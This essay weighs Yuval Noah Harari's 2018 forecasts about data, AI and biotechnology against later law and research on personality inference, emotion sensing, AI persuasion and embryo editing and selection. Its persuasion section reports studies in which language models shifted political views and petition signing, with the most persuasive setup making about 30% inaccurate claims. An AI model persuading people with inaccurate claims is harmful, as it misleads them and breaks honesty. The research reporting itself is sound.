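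Control of AI still depends partly on machinery, the asset that Harari said data was replacing. When the United States set out to slow China's progress in AI in October 2022, it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo troubled the company more than any shortage of money. The strongest models come from a few companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that can pay for the vast numbers of chips and the data centres needed to train and run them. Much of the text they train on comes from the public internet, where others can copy it too. Harari himself said at Davos that anyone can copy data at almost no cost, which ought to make it hard to monopolise. Advanced chips are much easier to withhold, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them.

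Data does, however, matter as much as Harari said for controlling particular people. Even a company with all the world's chips can't identify a protester without a photograph to compare. Compute also can't fill in what people leave unsaid. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that neither more computing power nor more data solves this authoritarian data problem. So Harari was probably wrong that data is what builds the most powerful AI, but right that a police state needs it to control people. His warning about control resting in too few hands still holds, and may even be stronger, because compute is harder to share out than data.

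### What the law has done

Harari asked in 2018 who should own data, and lawmakers have mostly avoided the question by granting rights over data instead. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect four months after the speech. It lets people see, correct and move their personal data, and in some cases have it deleted, but it doesn't make them its owners. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products such as cars and watches obtain the data those products generate and pass it to another company. China has had a comparable privacy law since 2021, but it restrains companies much more than it restrains the state, so it does little to reduce the danger Harari saw in nationalising data.

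The EU's AI Act addresses his fears more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring, the untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and software that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It allows the police to use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. An employer in the EU therefore couldn't make staff wear a bracelet that detects how they feel about the boss. But the Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a secret police force would normally claim that exemption.

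## Can algorithms read people better than they read themselves, and is humanity splitting biologically?

Both of Harari's forecasts depend on the claim that somebody can "hack" a human being. He turned the claim into a formula in his 2020 speech, which the World Economic Forum published: B × C × D = AHH. B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data and AHH for the ability to hack humans. The terms have no units, so nobody could calculate anything with the formula, but multiplying them implies that if biological knowledge is close to zero, no amount of computing power or data will make up for it.

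Gleiser doubted in 2018 that anybody would ever have enough data. He thought it "highly implausible" that anyone could monitor about 85 billion neurons and the chemical signals crossing trillions of synapses, because every instrument has limited precision. But he conceded that governments and companies could do a lot of damage with far less. A 2023 brain-scanning study supports both points. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the gist of stories that people were hearing in an MRI scanner, without reading individual neurons. However, each volunteer first had to spend about sixteen hours in the scanner and could spoil the result by thinking about something else, so the method needs more cooperation than a secret police force could count on.

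The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan made a different objection in the 2022 Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*. Narayanan argued that nobody can infer an emotion from a bodily measurement without knowing the context, since an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Narayanan quotes, likewise denies that facial movements have an "inherent emotional meaning". Narayanan was criticizing Harari's books and the biometric bracelet he described in 2020, not the 2018 speech, but the speech relies on the same idea.

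Gleiser and Narayanan mostly argued about measurements of the body. Harari's word "hacking" also covers working out what people are like from what they do online, and changing their minds. Software can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so each needs a separate test.

### Working out what people are like

Some of the best evidence for Harari's claim about algorithms came from a study published three years before his speech, which he had already used in *Homo Deus*. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) used the Facebook Likes of 86,220 volunteers to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with those answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Predictions by the volunteers' Facebook friends had a correlation of 0.49.

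Large language models have done worse with Facebook posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave two models up to two years of posts by each of 1,214 Italian users. Even when the researchers combined both models and both years, the correlations between the models' personality estimates and the users' own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, which accounts for only about 3% to 10% of the variation in those answers. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, so it was probably responsible for some of the error.

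People reveal more when they speak freely. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven AI models rate people's personalities from daily video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The ratings agreed with people's own answers about as well as, or better than, ratings by friends and family had in earlier research. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the study included more than 160 people and did not collect ratings from their friends or relatives. In a related test covering mental health problems, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, the average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for raters who knew the person.

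A few minutes of honest speech therefore seem to give a model about as much information about a person as a friend has. Honesty probably matters, because people write Facebook posts for an audience and would be even more careful if it included the police.

More data doesn't always help, either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could answer a personality questionnaire as a particular person would. Giving the models that person's writing, or more of it, did not consistently improve their answers. The models did best with people near the average and often failed with those at the extremes, presumably the people a nervous government would most want to find. GPT-4, one of the models tested, is now old, and newer models may do better.

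These correlations can't show that an algorithm knows people better than they know themselves, because the researchers treated people's own answers as the truth. A model with a perfect correlation of 1 would only have matched those answers. To test Harari's claim, researchers have to compare how well the model and the person predict something else, such as the person's later behaviour. Youyou and colleagues did this for several outcomes, and the software predicted some of them, including drug use, better than people's own personality scores did. Wright and colleagues found that their models' ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, but it is still unknown whether AI could outdo self-reports on major matters such as health or career success. Harari's example of the boy who doesn't know he is gay is possible on this evidence, but far from typical.

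### Reading feelings from the body

Narayanan's objection holds up well for wearable devices. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues had 781 students in the Netherlands wear a smartwatch for three months and report several times a day how they felt. The watches' sleep data agreed with the students' own reports of their sleep. The match was weaker for tiredness, and most students showed little or no match for stress. Part of the problem may be that a watch can record bodily arousal as "stress" when its wearer is merely excited.

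A better sensor doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* reports that mental stress was still very hard to tell from physical activity in recordings of the heart's electrical signals. The volunteers were all fairly young, and the researchers expected the problem to be at least as hard in older people.

The evidence on faces is more divided. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors photographed responding to detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. But in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos, and researchers could predict the average feeling about each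 video very accurately from the viewers' faces, although individuals varied a great deal.

These findings are compatible, because individual quirks tend to cancel out in a crowd. A government that filmed a stadium could plausibly learn which line of the leader's speech fell flat, but it would have much more trouble identifying a citizen who secretly hated him.

Harari could reply that the government in his bracelet example does know the context, because it knows when the leader is speaking. It could compare each person's pulse during the speech with their pulse during the weather forecast. This would help, but the bracelet would still be much better at frightening people than at detecting what they think. The comparison couldn't separate anger from fear, and people who know they may go to a labour camp for the wrong pulse reading have good reason to be afraid.

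### Changing minds

The evidence that AI can change minds is much stronger, though the persuasion works differently from how Harari expected. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The study later appeared in *Science*, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes.

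Without personal data, the models moved people 8.5 points towards the assigned position, compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues report that personal data added only 0.43 points, and no method of using it added more than one point. Persuasion depended instead on the number of factual claims the model made. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, but almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

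Harari argued that knowing people's secrets gives power over them. In this experiment, a model given no personal data about its listener was about 95% as persuasive as one that had it. The data consisted of people's opinions, their reasons and facts such as age and party, so nobody has shown that medical records or a browsing history would add as little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that other experiments on personalised messages have found larger effects, and describes the findings as conflicting. Still, for now, data about individuals looks much less important to persuasion than Harari assumed.

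*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. AI seems to win by producing more arguments rather than by understanding its listeners more deeply.

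*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in all, in which AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition is free and takes a minute, so these results are little evidence of whether AI could get people to join a militia.

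All these participants were paid to take part, and many people would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle. If so, the companies that run popular chatbots and social media feeds have an advantage even without people's private data, because people already use their products.

Narayanan was less accurate about where AI was going. The essay endorses the AI researcher François Chollet's view that algorithms with cognitive autonomy were science fiction "for the foreseeable future". In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that public models could complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about half. People still give these models their goals, so Chollet's view may hold if autonomy means choosing one's own aims.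 But the models plan the work, use tools and correct their mistakes for hours at a time, which is much more autonomy than the essay's readers would have expected by now.

### Editing embryos

At Davos, Harari moved from hacking people to engineering them in a single sentence. In 2020 he added that governments, companies and armies would probably enhance intelligence and discipline while neglecting compassion. This prediction assumes that engineers can adjust such traits separately.

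Narayanan's essay gives a good example of why they can't. People with low activity of a gene called MAO-A are more likely to be violent, but many aren't. Those who grow up in loving homes very often do well, while severe abuse can make people violent whatever version of the gene they have. Changing the gene to make the species more peaceful would therefore change the odds of violence by an amount that depends on the child's home.

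In November 2018, ten months after Harari's speech, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin apparently kept a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

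Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. China has since made it a crime. In the United States, Congress has used the budget since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, but companies can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

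Several companies now want to edit the genes of human embryos. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, visited Origin Genomics in New York, whose founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on births from gene-edited embryos.

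A technology billionaire is paying for this research, which fits Harari's picture of an elite controlling the future of life, but the stated aim is to prevent disease. Correcting a single faulty gene is also much easier than making somebody cleverer, since thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence and nearly all have tiny effects. Preventing common diseases falls between the two in difficulty. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce the risk of conditions such as Alzheimer's. Doctors would first have to know which variants cause the disease and what else those variants do, and nobody can yet make that many edits safely in an embryo.

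### Choosing embryos

Polygenic embryo screening is already on sale. In 2025, Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo, Nucleus charged $5,999, and Herasight charged up to $50,000, all on top of the cost of IVF. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that clinics should not yet offer it, but no federal law in the United States forbids it.

The gain is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a couple has five healthy embryos and wants the child with the highest IQ. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

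gain = i × σ × √(R²/2)

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group usually exceeds the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos. σ is the spread of IQ in the population, which is 15 points. R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the genetic score predicts, and 10% is a fairly generous assumption. The formula halves R² because siblings differ genetically only about half as much as strangers. The result is 1.16 × 15 × 0.224, or about 3.9 points.

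The chosen child's IQ would still vary by about ten points either side of the prediction, because the score doesn't capture most of what makes siblings differ. The child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 60% of the time. Having ten embryos would raise the gain to just 5.2 points, and the top-scoring embryo might not lead to a birth, since many transferred embryos don't.

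Real scores may do worse than this. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos, using the scores available in 2019, would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. In most of the 28 large families they examined, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. Scores for traits such as education also partly reflect the homes that parents provide, which don't differ between embryos of the same couple.

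Selection can't give a child any variant that neither parent has, apart from the few new mutations that arise by chance, but its effects can add up over generations. If a closed group of families selected this way every time and married only among themselves, they might gain about 20 IQ points in five generations, or roughly 125 to 150 years. This assumes that the scores stay accurate, which is unlikely as the group's genes and surroundings change. A child with one parent from outside the group would have only about half of the accumulated advantage, and because members and outsiders could still have children together, they would belong to the same species. Harari's biological castes are therefore conceivable as a very strict aristocracy, but not as separate species on anything like his timescale.

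### Designing genomes, and who needs the data

AI has brought "evolution by intelligent design" closer in much simpler organisms. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, a model trained on DNA much as a language model is trained on text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. They started from a natural virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA, while a human genome has about three billion.

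This striking result supports Harari, but it also shows how much the designers still rely on selection. Neither they nor the model could predict which designs would work, so they grew them all in bacteria and kept the survivors, which nobody could ethically do with children.

Harari said the people who own the data would control such powers, but the evidence suggests that control doesn't depend on owning the data. The Arc Institute has published Evo's successor and the DNA data used to train it. He Jiankui used a method that scientists had described in journals. Approved researchers, including those at companies, can pay to use the genetic and health records of half a million volunteers in UK Biobank. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that Heliospect, a small embryo-screening company, had done so. 23andMe, which held the DNA data of about 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March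 2025 and sold the data and most of its business for $305 million.

Money and law do more to determine who can use these techniques. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but in December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some patients were obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States. People who can afford $50,000 can get around such a ban more easily than people who can't.

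Data still affects how well the product works. Most people in the large genetic databases have European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. A Nigerian couple might pay the same price as a Norwegian couple for a considerably worse prediction, because the databases include too few people with similar ancestry.
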